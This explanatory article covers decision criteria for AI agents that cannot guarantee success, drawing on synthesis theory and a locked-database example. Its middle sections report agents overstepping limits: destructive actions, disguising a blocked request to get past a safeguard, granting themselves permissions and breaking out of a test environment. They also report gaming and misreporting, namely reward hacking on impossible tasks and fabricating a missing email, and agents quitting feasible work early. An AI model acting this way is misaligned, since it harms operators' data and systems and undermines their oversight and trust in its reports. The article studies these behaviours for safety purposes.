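# What an AI agent should optimize when no strategy guarantees success

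## When can an agent not guarantee success?

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a robot, a trading program, or a person planning a journey. Whether it reaches the goal usually depends on more than its own choices. A delivery robot can choose its route but can't control the traffic. The agent's environment is everything outside its control that affects the outcome, including other people and programs.

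An agent can guarantee success at some tasks whatever the environment does, but at many others it cannot, so it needs something else to aim for. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed different aims, and some allow much more damage along the way than others. To compare them, we need a few exact terms and an example small enough to check by hand.

### Strategies and winning

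A history is the sequence of actions and events up to some moment. A strategy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. Unlike the plan "take the 8:15 train, then the bus", a strategy also specifies what to do if the 8:15 does not come. A goal divides complete courses of events into successes and failures. A winning strategy achieves the goal in every environment that the agent considers possible.

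The agent must use one strategy for all of those environments because it starts acting before it knows which one it is in. For example, a traveller at an unmarked fork has no time to turn back and thinks either of two maps could be correct. Each map has one road that leads home, but it is a different road on each, so the traveller has no winning strategy.

Computer scientists usually describe all this as a game in which two sides take turns. In the version that Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin use in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, the environment opens each round by setting the variables under its control, and the agent replies by setting its own. An agent strategy σ maps every sequence of environment moves so far to the agent's next move. An environment strategy ε does the same from the other side. Fix both and exactly one course of events follows, play(σ, ε). The strategy σ is winning for a goal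 φ if

play(σ, ε) satisfies φ for every environment strategy ε considered possible.

Treating the environment as an opponent only means requiring that the strategy succeed even in the worst possible sequence of events. The environment need not be hostile or have any goals.

### A locked database

Suppose that an agent must migrate a database to a new system before a deadline, and another process has locked the database. The agent considers three environments possible. In environment 1 the lock clears in time. In environment 2 it does not, but forcing the migration works. In environment 3 it does not, and forcing destroys data. (That last outcome is not far-fetched: an AI coding agent wiped a startup's production database and its backups in nine seconds, as Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.)

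We compare three strategies. Under Wait, the agent migrates the database if the lock clears and otherwise reports failure. Under Force, it waits just as long, but forces the migration if the lock still holds. Under Stop, it reports failure immediately. Each outcome has a payoff, a number for how good it is. Success has a payoff of 10, a safe failure 0, and destroyed data −100.

| Strategy | Environment 1: lock clears | Environment 2: lock stays, forcing works | Environment 3: lock stays, forcing destroys data |
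|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Force | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where a criterion calls for probabilities, they are 0.60 for environment 1, 0.35 for environment 2 and 0.05 for environment 3.

No row has a 10 in every column. Wait fails in environments 2 and 3, Force fails in environment 3, and Stop fails in every environment. A fourth strategy would not help, because in environment 3 the lock outlasts the deadline and forcing destroys data, so the agent cannot successfully migrate the database.

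This is worse than the traveller's situation, because a map would get the traveller home, but an agent that knew it was in environment 3 would still fail. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper proved in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* that the worse situation is the normal one. If the environment can react to the agent in any way, then for practically any goal that people write down, either the agent or the environment has a winning strategy. So when the agent has none, some single environment makes every strategy it could try fail, even if the agent knows in advance exactly how that environment behaves. The fork is an exception only because a map cannot react to the traveller's choice.

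Environments 2 and 3 also look identical until the agent forces the migration. In both, the lock has stayed in place up to the deadline, so the agent has seen the same history. Since a strategy gives one action per history, the agent cannot force the migration in environment 2 but report failure in environment 3. A dry run that distinguished the two environments would allow a strategy with payoffs 10, 10 and 0. This would be better than every strategy in the table, but it would still not guarantee success.

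### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a strategy from a logical statement of the goal. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in 1957, and Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969 by recasting it as a game between a system and its environment, as Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*. A second wave of work came in the 1980s, after Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a language for stating what such systems should do. The most common variety, linear temporal logic, adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not", including G ("always") and F ("eventually"). For example, G(request → F grant) means that every request eventually receives a grant.

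Finkbeiner illustrates the method with an arbiter, a circuit that shares one communication line between two clients. It must eventually answer each client's requests and never give both clients a grant at the same time. One simple winning strategy is to ignore the requests and alternate grants between the clients forever.

The database task can be expressed in the same language. Its goal is F migrated, which no strategy guarantees. The agent can, however, guarantee G ¬destroyed ("data is never destroyed") by choosing either Wait or Stop. F migrated is false both after a safe failure and after the database is destroyed, so only the payoffs, 0 and −100, distinguish these outcomes.

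How does a program find out whether a winning strategy exists? It works backwards from success. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, set out the standard computation for tasks that end after finitely many steps:

- W₀ contains the states in which the agent has already achieved the goal.
- Wₙ₊₁ contains everything in Wₙ, plus every state in which some action of the agent leads into Wₙ whatever the environment does in response.

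The program repeats the second step until the set stops growing. If the starting state is in the set, the agent can win by taking, in each state, the action that brought that state into the set.

In the database example, W₀ contains "migrated". The program adds "lock cleared" next, because the agent can migrate from there. It never adds "deadline reached, lock still holding", because reporting failure counts as a failure and forcing may destroy data. It never adds the starting state either, because stopping fails and waiting may lead to "deadline reached, lock still holding". The set stops growing without including the starting state, so the program returns "unrealizable".

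Cao and colleagues call classical synthesis all-or-nothing because the program either returns a strategy that guarantees the goal or reports that the goal is unrealizable and returns no strategy. It returns the same result for a task that fails in one environment out of a thousand as for a task that fails in all of them.

This strictness is useful when an engineer is checking a design. Finkbeiner's *Tutorial* describes a coffee machine that must brew for two full cycles once someone presses start, and must stop immediately and permanently once someone presses power-off. If a customer presses start and then power-off, the machine cannot obey both rules. The engineer has written a bad specification and needs to know that it is "unrealizable". An agent with a locked database and a deadline is in a different position, because its goal contains no mistake and it still has to act.

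### Assumptions, and what happens when they are false

The usual way to win back a guarantee is to rule some environments out. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines an environment assumption as any non-empty set of environment strategies, and the agent then has to win only against the members of that set. (The set must have members because against an empty set every strategy wins trivially.)

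*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example simplified from real hardware design. A system receives the signals "request" and "cancel" and sends the signal "grant". Every request must be followed by a grant at some later step, and no grant may directly follow a step that contained a cancel or a grant. An environment that sends cancel at every step blocks all grants, so the specification is unrealizable. A winning strategy exists if we assume that cancel never arrives, but a system built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal, which presumably has a purpose. The weaker assumption that each request is followed by some later step without a cancel is enough.

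Chatterjee and colleagues show that a program cannot always find the mildest sufficient assumption by itself, because in some cases no single mildest assumption exists and in others finding one is computationally intractable. A more modest approach, when a specification is unrealizable, is to compute a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat the agent. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) analyses the counter-strategy and derives candidate assumptions that exclude it.

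In the database example, the counter-strategy is environment 3, and the obvious assumption to exclude it is that forcing never destroys data. Force is the only one of the three strategies that succeeds in both remaining environments, so synthesis under this assumption returns Force, with a valid proof. But on the probabilities above, the assumption is false in 5% of cases, and in those cases the agent destroys the data despite the proof.

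Assuming that locks always clear in time creates a different problem. Only environment 1 remains, where Wait and Force both win, so a synthesis program could return either. They differ only in what they do when the lock fails to clear, which the assumption rules out.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) traces this indifference to the formula assumption → guarantee, which most synthesis methods use. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so once the environment has broken the assumption, every further action satisfies the formula. The paper's example is a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the system may stop serving planes altogether. Ignoring one plane, or answering all of them a little late, would be better, but the formula ranks all three responses equally.

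A system can even satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare it to a football coach who promises the owners a victory provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep that promise by winning the match, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Aminof and colleagues rule this out by accepting only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the agent does. This restriction prevents the agent from forcing the assumption to fail, but it doesn't help with the 101st plane, where the environment breaks the assumption on its own.

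Other agents can also make success impossible to guarantee. In *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues model several AI agents that each rely on assumptions about the rest. If one agent uses a strategy outside the set that another assumed, the other's goal may or may not hold. Enlarging the assumed set protects against more of these strategies, but it can also make the goal harder to guarantee, and past some point no winning strategy is left. A designer can therefore nearly always get a guarantee by assuming more about the other agents, but the guarantee then covers fewer of their possible strategies.

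### What the agent knows about its environment

The discussion so far has considered only which outcomes are possible. Synthesis from logical specifications does the same, and Aminof and colleagues point out that they have no information about how probable the environment's reactions are. They contrast this with Markov decision processes, models that specify the probability of each situation an action can lead to. Methods for those models always return a strategy, because they can compare average results even when no outcome is certain.

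An agent may instead know the probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives the example of European roulette, where a bet on a single number wins with probability 1/37. Or the agent may have to guess them. A bet on a football match depends on things like whether a midfielder gets sent off or a striker gets injured, and there are no equally likely outcomes to count, as there are in roulette. Economists, following Frank Knight's work of 1921, call the roulette case "risk" and the football case "uncertainty", but according to *Decision Theory*, writers don't all define these terms the same way. It is therefore safer to say whether an agent knows only what is possible, knows the probabilities, or guesses them.

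Decision-makers often calculate with probabilities they don't know. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair dice and coins, and that people who treat the probabilities in a real decision as known have chosen to simplify it. This can be reasonable, as in Stefánsson's example of a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million similar patients and acts as if the probability were known.

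The database agent might be in either position. Suppose its operator has logs of 10,000 similar migrations, all run with Force, and 500 of them destroyed data. Then 0.05 is about as well founded as the patient's 99%. If the true rate is 5% but the operator has logs of only 20 migrations, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them destroyed data, and an agent relying on those logs could easily conclude that forcing is safe. Subjective expected utility, which *Descriptive Decision Theory* presents as the standard theory of choice, treats a guess of 0.05 the same way as a measured rate of 0.05.

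The agent's list of possibilities can also be incomplete. Stefánsson describes decisions in which the agent has not thought of every relevant state of the world, and suggests that whether to use solar geo-engineering against climate change is such a decision. In the database example, there might be an environment 4, in which forcing works but breaks the billing system. An agent that never thought of environment 4 has no column or probability for it, so in effect it assumes, without noticing, that environment 4 can't happen.

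### Four criteria

With no winning strategy to be had, the agent needs another rule for choosing among Wait, Force and Stop. There are four main candidates:

- Best effort: avoid any strategy that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
- Maximin: choose the strategy whose worst outcome is best.
- Expected utility: choose the strategy with the highest average payoff, weighting each outcome by its probability.
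- Satisficing: accept any strategy that reaches a set threshold, without looking for the best.

Best effort and maximin can work with only a list of possible environments. Expected utility also needs probabilities, known or guessed. Satisficing needs someone to set a threshold.

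## What do AI agents do when they cannot finish a task?

Current AI agents do not explicitly follow any of these four criteria. Most are language models, programs that have learned to write text and code from many examples, connected to tools for running commands, editing files and sending messages. Users describe tasks in ordinary language, normally without giving payoffs or probabilities. An agent's training and instructions determine what it does if the database is still locked at the deadline, and people find this out mainly by observing the agent.

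When AI companies publish a new model, they also publish a long document called a system card, which reports some of what they have seen agents do. Other researchers have given agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly and counted how many cheated.

### What "reckless" means

The term "reckless" comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company released in April to selected partners only. It describes a model that seems to disregard explicit or common-sense safety limits. Anthropic uses the word loosely, without implying anything about how the model reasons or assesses risk.

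The definition concerns what the agent does, whatever the result. In the database example, an agent that forces the migration risks losing data that its operator obviously wants to keep. This is equally reckless in environment 2, where forcing happens to work, and environment 3, where the data is lost, because the agent has seen the same history in both.

In one incident Anthropic described, a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that ending only that evaluation was difficult, so the task was not blocked and the agent could have finished it safely.

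In another incident, a safeguard stopped an earlier version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again. A second safeguard blocked that attempt.

Anthropic says it is fairly confident that such behavior reflects, "at least loosely", attempts to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuit of an unrelated hidden goal. In a separate risk assessment of the same model, it describes misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks". Anthropic is judging its own product, but the incidents fit its interpretation, since in each one the agent was working on something a person had asked for. However, in rare cases earlier versions of the model also tried to hide what they had done, and Anthropic found internal activity associated with concealment while they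 did it.

Anthropic built a test in which an agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. The agent has little time and nobody to ask. It fails if it takes a destructive action that nobody authorized. It also fails if it is ineffective, which means that it refuses before it has found a real obstacle or gives up at the first difficulty without looking for a safe alternative. These failures correspond closely to Force and Stop in our example, and the behavior that Anthropic wants corresponds to Wait. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%.

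In more than 99% of runs, the model did roughly what Wait prescribes, but an operator who ran 10,000 tasks like these should still expect about 30 destructive runs. Anthropic considers this model both its best-aligned and probably its riskiest, and compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. The test was also a simulation, in which another model made up the results of the agent's commands. The company admits that it has trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated audits, and the serious incidents happened in such sessions.

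### Rates in a later model

Two months later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic monitored most of its internal use of the model and found attempts to get around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model), about the same rate as for Mythos Preview. In another group of cases, also below 0.01%, a safeguard refused a command and the model then interpreted its instructions as granting permissions that nobody had given.

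The same card reports that Anthropic flagged 1–2% of coding sessions as destructive. This rate is much higher, but the two aren't directly comparable. One session can contain many completions, and a session counts as destructive if the agent deletes files or alters a live database without adequate permission, whether or not it had met an obstacle.

To compare models, Anthropic took sessions in which an agent had done something destructive, cut them off just before the destructive action, and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do damage, but its damage spread further, for instance to shared databases instead of local code. Mythos 5 was also destructive more often than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, so this behavior does not automatically disappear as models improve.

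One case in the card closely resembles our locked database. During an evaluation, Mythos 5 lacked permission to edit the files its task required, so it set up a workaround that would grant it access and then remove itself. It assumed in its reasoning that a reasonable operator would prefer "a safe, transparent workaround rather than fail", and it described the workaround openly in its final message to the user.

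The agent guessed that its operator preferred an unauthorized but disclosed workaround to a reported failure. It may have been right, but permissions exist partly so that agents don't have to make such guesses. An agent that reports the problem first leaves the decision to someone who knows which outcome the operator prefers.

Anthropic has also tested agents on tasks designed to be impossible, such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The agent should report the problem, but it may instead write the missing email itself and send that. Mythos 5 used such workarounds slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, whatever the instructions, though instructions that discouraged them lowered the rate.

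Agents also make the opposite mistake and give up on tasks they could finish. People who tried Mythos 5 before its release complained that it stopped complex work early for unclear reasons. In one test it was supposed to search a collection of documents exhaustively, but it ran one search and declared that nothing relevant existed. It had used almost none of its text allowance, but a tool for interpreting its internal activity suggested that it believed the allowance was nearly gone. Anthropic warns that the tool can be wrong. If the agent did believe this, stopping early would have been sensible had the allowance really been that low.

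In all of these tests, a model may behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examined Mythos 5 before its release, asked the model to tell real usage data from artificial copies. It was right 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in the institute's main evaluation, but a model can recognize a test without saying so. Monitoring real use avoids some of this problem, but it catches only the misconduct that the monitor recognizes.

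### Coding tasks that nobody can complete

In ordinary use, it is often unclear whether a task was impossible. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues introduced ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that are known to be impossible because at least one of each task's automatic tests contradicts its description. For example, the description might ask for a program that adds numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated, either by tampering with the test or by writing code that gives the wrong answer where the test expects it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

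In the database example, these tasks leave out environment 1, so the lock never clears and the agent must either admit failure or break a rule.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used such tasks in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. The designs and predictions were fixed before the experiments ran. Every agent received a rule against cheating and an instruction to write ABORT and explain why if the task was impossible as specified. The table shows cheating rates for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, in several of the experiments.

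| Situation of the agent | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, knowing that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| In a team, having seen only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| In a team, having seen a teammate's cheat that the system accepted | 94% |
| Having seen a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Agents had an abort option in every row, so Vaid's experiments cannot measure how much having one reduces cheating, though it may reduce it a lot. They do show that offering one is not enough to prevent cheating. Of 68 agents that saw a single sentence about what the system accepts, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and no such sentence.

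A likely reason is that the abort instruction permits the agent to fail, but the acceptance sentence, which defines success, doesn't count an honest report of failure. A designer could make that report part of the formal goal. Agents often cited a teammate's accepted cheat as their reason for copying it. Vaid also looked inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the internal pattern that appears when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for one with explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49. Those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

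Examples of honest failure did little to reduce cheating. When the team's record included a note from an agent that had aborted, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. Seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test even raised cheating from 0% to 14%, although no cheat was visible. A direct warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule worked much better, but mainly when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

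These percentages may not hold for AI agents in general, because more than 16,000 of the 20,111 agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid put it in the same position, where it could see an accepted cheat.

Some of the cheating may have been an attempt to do what the user wanted, since an agent might reasonably trust the test over the description when the two disagree. Vaid checked this by adding a note that the test was faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for the older model gpt-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. So the broken tests may have misled some agents about the goal, but most gpt-5.6-luna agents still cheated despite the note.

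An agent's response to an impossible task also depends partly on whether its training ever rewarded cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on one part of ImpossibleBench rose from 3% to 38%. When they first taught the model written principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation, it still learned to cheat on the coding tasks.

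### Stopping, asking for help or carrying on

An agent that cannot finish a task can fail honestly by stopping, refusing, asking a person what to do, or continuing with the parts it can still do. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, studied this choice with seven ImpossibleBench tasks and three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each task had a real bug to fix and a contradictory test that the agent was not allowed to change. Zhang varied the wording of the instructions, how easily the agent could edit files, and what it was told about the rule. Some agents were told that another agent had changed the test and either had or had not been penalized. Others received a forged message that someone had authorized the change.

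No agent changed the test in any of the 150 valid runs without the forged message. In the 52 runs with it, Sol changed the test twice and Gemini once, though Gemini reversed its change on the next turn. Both of Sol's violations happened when it had full access to the computer, and it seriously considered the change in 5 of those 7 runs. With more restricted tools, which still allowed the edit but made it more laborious, Sol considered the change in one of 7 runs and never made it.

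How an honest run ended depended mostly on the wording of the instructions. Under Zhang's strict wording, Fable referred the problem to a person in every run. The benchmark's original wording told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, and Fable made no referrals in the seven runs that used this wording without extra information. Fable never changed the test under either wording. Referrals matter to an operator because they give someone the chance to fix the test, while an agent that stops may leave that person to discover the problem later.

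Each model had only two to seven runs in each condition, and two violations in seven runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Still, both studies suggest that agents are more likely to commit violations when they appear to have permission. That permission came from a sentence about what the system accepts in one study and from a forged authorization in the other.

The two studies differ on how much agents influence each other. Vaid's agents readily copied their teammates, while Zhang's ignored news of a colleague's violation. The studies used different models, which could fully explain this. But Vaid's agents also saw code that passed the test, which gave them a method to copy, whereas Zhang's were told only that a colleague had broken the rule.

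### A signal that the task is going badly

*Breaking Bad* (2026) examines whether something changes inside a model before it cheats. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues had three open models write short stories about everyday tasks that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. The researchers then computed the average difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story, and used it as a gauge while the models worked on coding tasks. The gauge rose with the number of failed attempts reported to a model, but did not respond in the same way to other numbers in the same sentence.

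In Qwen3.6-27B, one of the three, the signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's activity over the ten turns before a cheat. It barely rose in runs without cheating. After the cheat, it fell almost to its level in runs on solvable tasks.

The researchers also changed the signal directly. On one impossible task where Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time, moderately reducing the signal lowered the rate to 39%. On another, strengthening it raised the rate from 41% to 87%. This is good evidence that the signal helps cause cheating in this model.

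With the signal moderately reduced, the agents still recognized that the tests were contradictory, but those that did not cheat kept submitting honest repairs until they ran out of attempts. They became more persistent but no more inclined to report failure. A stronger reduction eliminated cheating, but the model then had trouble recognizing failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly announced that the tests had passed when they had not, which is like reporting that a database migration succeeded when the database was still locked.

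The signal does not reliably indicate cheating either. In 73% of Qwen's honest runs, it at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, it was high in failing runs whether or not the model went on to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore treat it as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, with no fixed threshold at which cheating begins.

### Cheating when an honest route is open

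Agents can misbehave even when they are not stuck, so designers cannot concentrate only on detecting impossible tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on data-analysis tasks with a planted flaw that let an agent inflate its public score. In two of the three tasks, the agent could also make real progress honestly. In the third, the answers were random coin flips, so the honest course was to report that there was nothing to find.

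Two AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as cheating. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with an honest route, and 16.3% on the one without. Across all tasks, an explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%.

Having no legitimate way to make progress does not seem to be the main cause of cheating, since the coin-flip task would then have produced the most of it. The comparison is imperfect because the judges disagreed more about that task than about the others, and they did not count agents that looked at the answers but didn't use them in their final submission. Even so, the high rates on the other two tasks are hard to explain this way. The agents that cheated there had a legitimate way to make progress and took a shortcut to a higher score, a problem that better handling of impossible tasks would not solve.

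### Two incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, the agents escaped from their test environment while OpenAI was evaluating them on a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark. They seem to have been blocked on their task before the break-in. Zhang, summarizing the public investigations, describes agents that kept trying after the ordinary routes had failed, looked for other routes, and shared techniques with one another. Khursheed and colleagues report that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

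In the other incident, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 "went to extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The company found two recurring problems in this and other cybersecurity incidents. One was recklessness, which it describes here as willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Both problems can occur even when nothing blocks the agent's approach to the task. Anthropic considers these cases more serious than the ones in its earlier system cards.

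The database example helps to separate the two problems. Suppose the agent wrongly believes it is working on a practice copy. It sees no harm in destroying data, so it enters 0 in the table where the true payoff is −100. In its table, Force yields 10, 10 and 0 in the three environments, while Wait yields 10, 0 and 0. Force dominates Wait because it does better in environment 2 and equally well in the others. The agent could therefore apply a good criterion and still destroy the data. Changing the criterion would not help, but a rule to treat every system as real until someone confirms otherwise might.

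### Inferring a criterion from behavior

We can't infer from the evidence that an agent that reports failure is planning for the worst case, or that one that cheats is maximizing something. Suppose an agent finds the lock still in place and reports failure. It may be following maximin, or it may be maximizing expected utility while believing that forcing the lock destroys the data half the time. Forcing would then have an average payoff of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, far worse than the 0 for a safe failure. The agent may also have followed an instruction to stop, like the one in the ImpossibleBench wording given to Fable, without comparing any outcomes.

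It is just as hard to tell why an agent forces the migration. It could be ignoring the risk to the data, or it could have weighed that risk carefully and put the chance of loss at one in a thousand. The average payoff of forcing would then be 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89, and the same expected-utility rule would favor Force. Written reasoning gives some clues, such as Mythos 5's remark about what a reasonable operator would prefer, but a model's explanation can leave out the real causes of its behavior.

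To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to keep the task fixed and vary the size and probability of the damage, as studies of models' attitudes to risk vary the stakes of a gamble. An agent following maximin would refuse to force the migration however small the chance of losing the data, while an agent maximizing expected utility would switch to Force once that chance was low enough. The experiments on impossible tasks varied permission, company, wording, tools and internal signals, but not the size or probability of the damage.

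## What does it mean to do one's best without a guarantee?

Defining best effort requires a goal and a list of possible environments, but no payoffs, probabilities or threshold. A strategy fails the criterion only if another strategy succeeds in every environment where it does and in at least one more.

Bloem and colleagues list "Never Give Up" among the aims of synthesis. In their example, a flight control system may cope with many more than 100 planes as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once. If the system stopped trying whenever it could not guarantee success, it would fail even when the worst case did not happen.

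### Comparing two strategies

For a goal φ, let Win(σ) be the set of possible environments in which the strategy σ achieves φ. The definitions that Aminof and colleagues use then amount to comparing these sets:

- σ₁ is at least as good as σ₂ if Win(σ₁) contains all of Win(σ₂).
- σ₁ dominates σ₂ if Win(σ₁) contains all of Win(σ₂) and at least one more environment.
- σ is a best-effort strategy if no strategy dominates it.

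In the database example, Wait succeeds in environment 1 and Stop succeeds in no environment, so Wait dominates Stop. An agent that reports failure immediately is therefore not doing its best.

A winning strategy is always best-effort, because it succeeds in every possible environment and no other strategy can succeed in more. If a winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy also wins. A strategy σ that does not win fails in at least one environment, while the winning strategy succeeds in all of them, so the winning strategy dominates σ and σ is not best-effort. An agent that looks for a best-effort strategy therefore never misses an available guarantee of success.

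### Earlier versions of the idea

Game theorists call a strategy "admissible" if no other strategy dominates it. *Admissibility in Games* (2008) studies players whose rationality includes avoiding dominated strategies. In an example from *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games* (Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas, 2013), one player chooses A or B, and the other chooses C or D. A gives the first player 0 against C and 1 against D, while B gives 1 against both, so B dominates A. The second player does better with C against A and with D against B, so neither C nor D dominates the other. But if the second player expects the first to avoid A, D is better.

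Repeating this reasoning until it rules out no more strategies makes sense only if the players know each other's goals and trust each other to be rational. Best-effort synthesis stops after the first round, because a database lock has no goals to reason about.

In 2007, Berwanger extended admissibility to games that can go on forever (Brenguier, Pauly and colleagues, 2017, *Admissibility in Games with Imperfect Information*). Berwanger showed that admissible strategies always exist in these games if each player either wins or loses and everyone sees every move.

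Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, applied the idea to situations where a player cannot force a win, and developed it further in a 2009 paper. The classical theory treats all strategies as equally good in those situations. Faella objected that the opponent often represents something that is not hostile and may behave randomly or even helpfully. Engineers also often give the opponent more moves in the model than it has in reality. In both cases, a player who keeps trying may win even though no strategy guarantees it.

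Faella also considered assuming that the opponent is equally likely to make any move, and maximizing the probability of winning. This gives a more specific answer, but it depends on a strong assumption about the opponent. Dominance needs no such assumption, and when several strategies remain, a designer can use a further goal to choose among them.

### A test for each history

Comparing a strategy with every alternative in every environment is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many of both. Checking the strategy one history at a time is an equivalent test, which Aminof and colleagues credit to Berwanger and to their own earlier work.

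Take a history h that the strategy σ can reach, and consider only the possible environments that lead to h when the agent follows σ. Then σ is:

- winning at h if it achieves the goal in all of these environments;
- losing at h if it achieves the goal in none of them;
- pending at h if it achieves the goal in some but not all.

Each history gets the best label that any strategy can get there. So a history is pending when success is possible from it but no strategy guarantees it. A strategy is best-effort exactly when its label matches the history's label at every history it can reach.

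Suppose that σ falls short of this at some history h. We can change σ so that it follows a strategy that has the better label from h onwards, and leave it unchanged everywhere else. If h is winning, the changed strategy succeeds in every environment that leads to h, while σ fails in at least one. If h is pending, the changed strategy succeeds in at least one of these environments, while σ fails in all of them. The changed strategy therefore dominates σ in both cases.

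Suppose that σ passes the test, but a rival strategy succeeds in some environment where σ fails. The two act alike up to some history h and then take different actions. The history h is not losing, because the rival can succeed from it, and it is not winning, because σ passes the test but can still fail from it. So h is pending. There is therefore an environment ε₁ leading to h in which σ succeeds, and an environment ε₂ leading to h in which the rival fails. Consider a third environment that also leads to h, then responds like ε₁ if the agent takes σ's action at h and like ε₂ if it takes the rival's. Any assumption written in temporal logic that allows ε₁ and ε₂ also allows this third environment. In it σ succeeds and the rival fails, so the rival does not dominate σ.

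Brenguier and colleagues show that the test can be simplified for safety goals, which only require the agent to keep something bad from happening. For these goals, it is enough that the agent never takes an action that turns a winning history into a pending one, or a pending history into a losing one. This rule is too weak for a goal like F migrated. If there were no deadline, an agent could put off the migration forever. Success would remain possible at every step, so no single action would lower the label of the history, but the agent's strategy would be losing because it never migrates anything.

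### Why a best-effort strategy always exists

The same test explains why there is always a best-effort strategy for a temporal-logic goal if the agent can see what the environment does. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) construct one by starting with any strategy and finding a history where it gets a worse label than it could. From that history onwards, they replace it with a strategy that gets the best label. They then repeat the process for the next history that needs repair.

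Later repairs do not undo earlier ones. After a repair at a winning history, the strategy succeeds whatever happens next, so no later history needs repair. After a repair at a pending history, at least one possible course of events leads to success. A later repair can interrupt that course only at a winning history, where it replaces a possible success with a guaranteed one. The process may go on forever, but each history has only finitely many earlier histories, so its action eventually stops changing. The strategy made up of these final actions passes the test at every history.

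An agent that cannot see everything may have no best-effort strategy. In an example by Brenguier and colleagues, the player in effect has to act after a hidden event has occurred. An agent might, for instance, be allowed to press a button only once, and succeed if a light in another room is already on. Waiting ten minutes succeeds whenever waiting nine does, and also if the light comes on during the tenth minute. Every waiting time is therefore dominated by a longer one, but an agent that waits forever never succeeds, so no strategy is best-effort. With a deadline, waiting until the last moment would be best, and games of finite length always have admissible strategies.

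### Requests and grants

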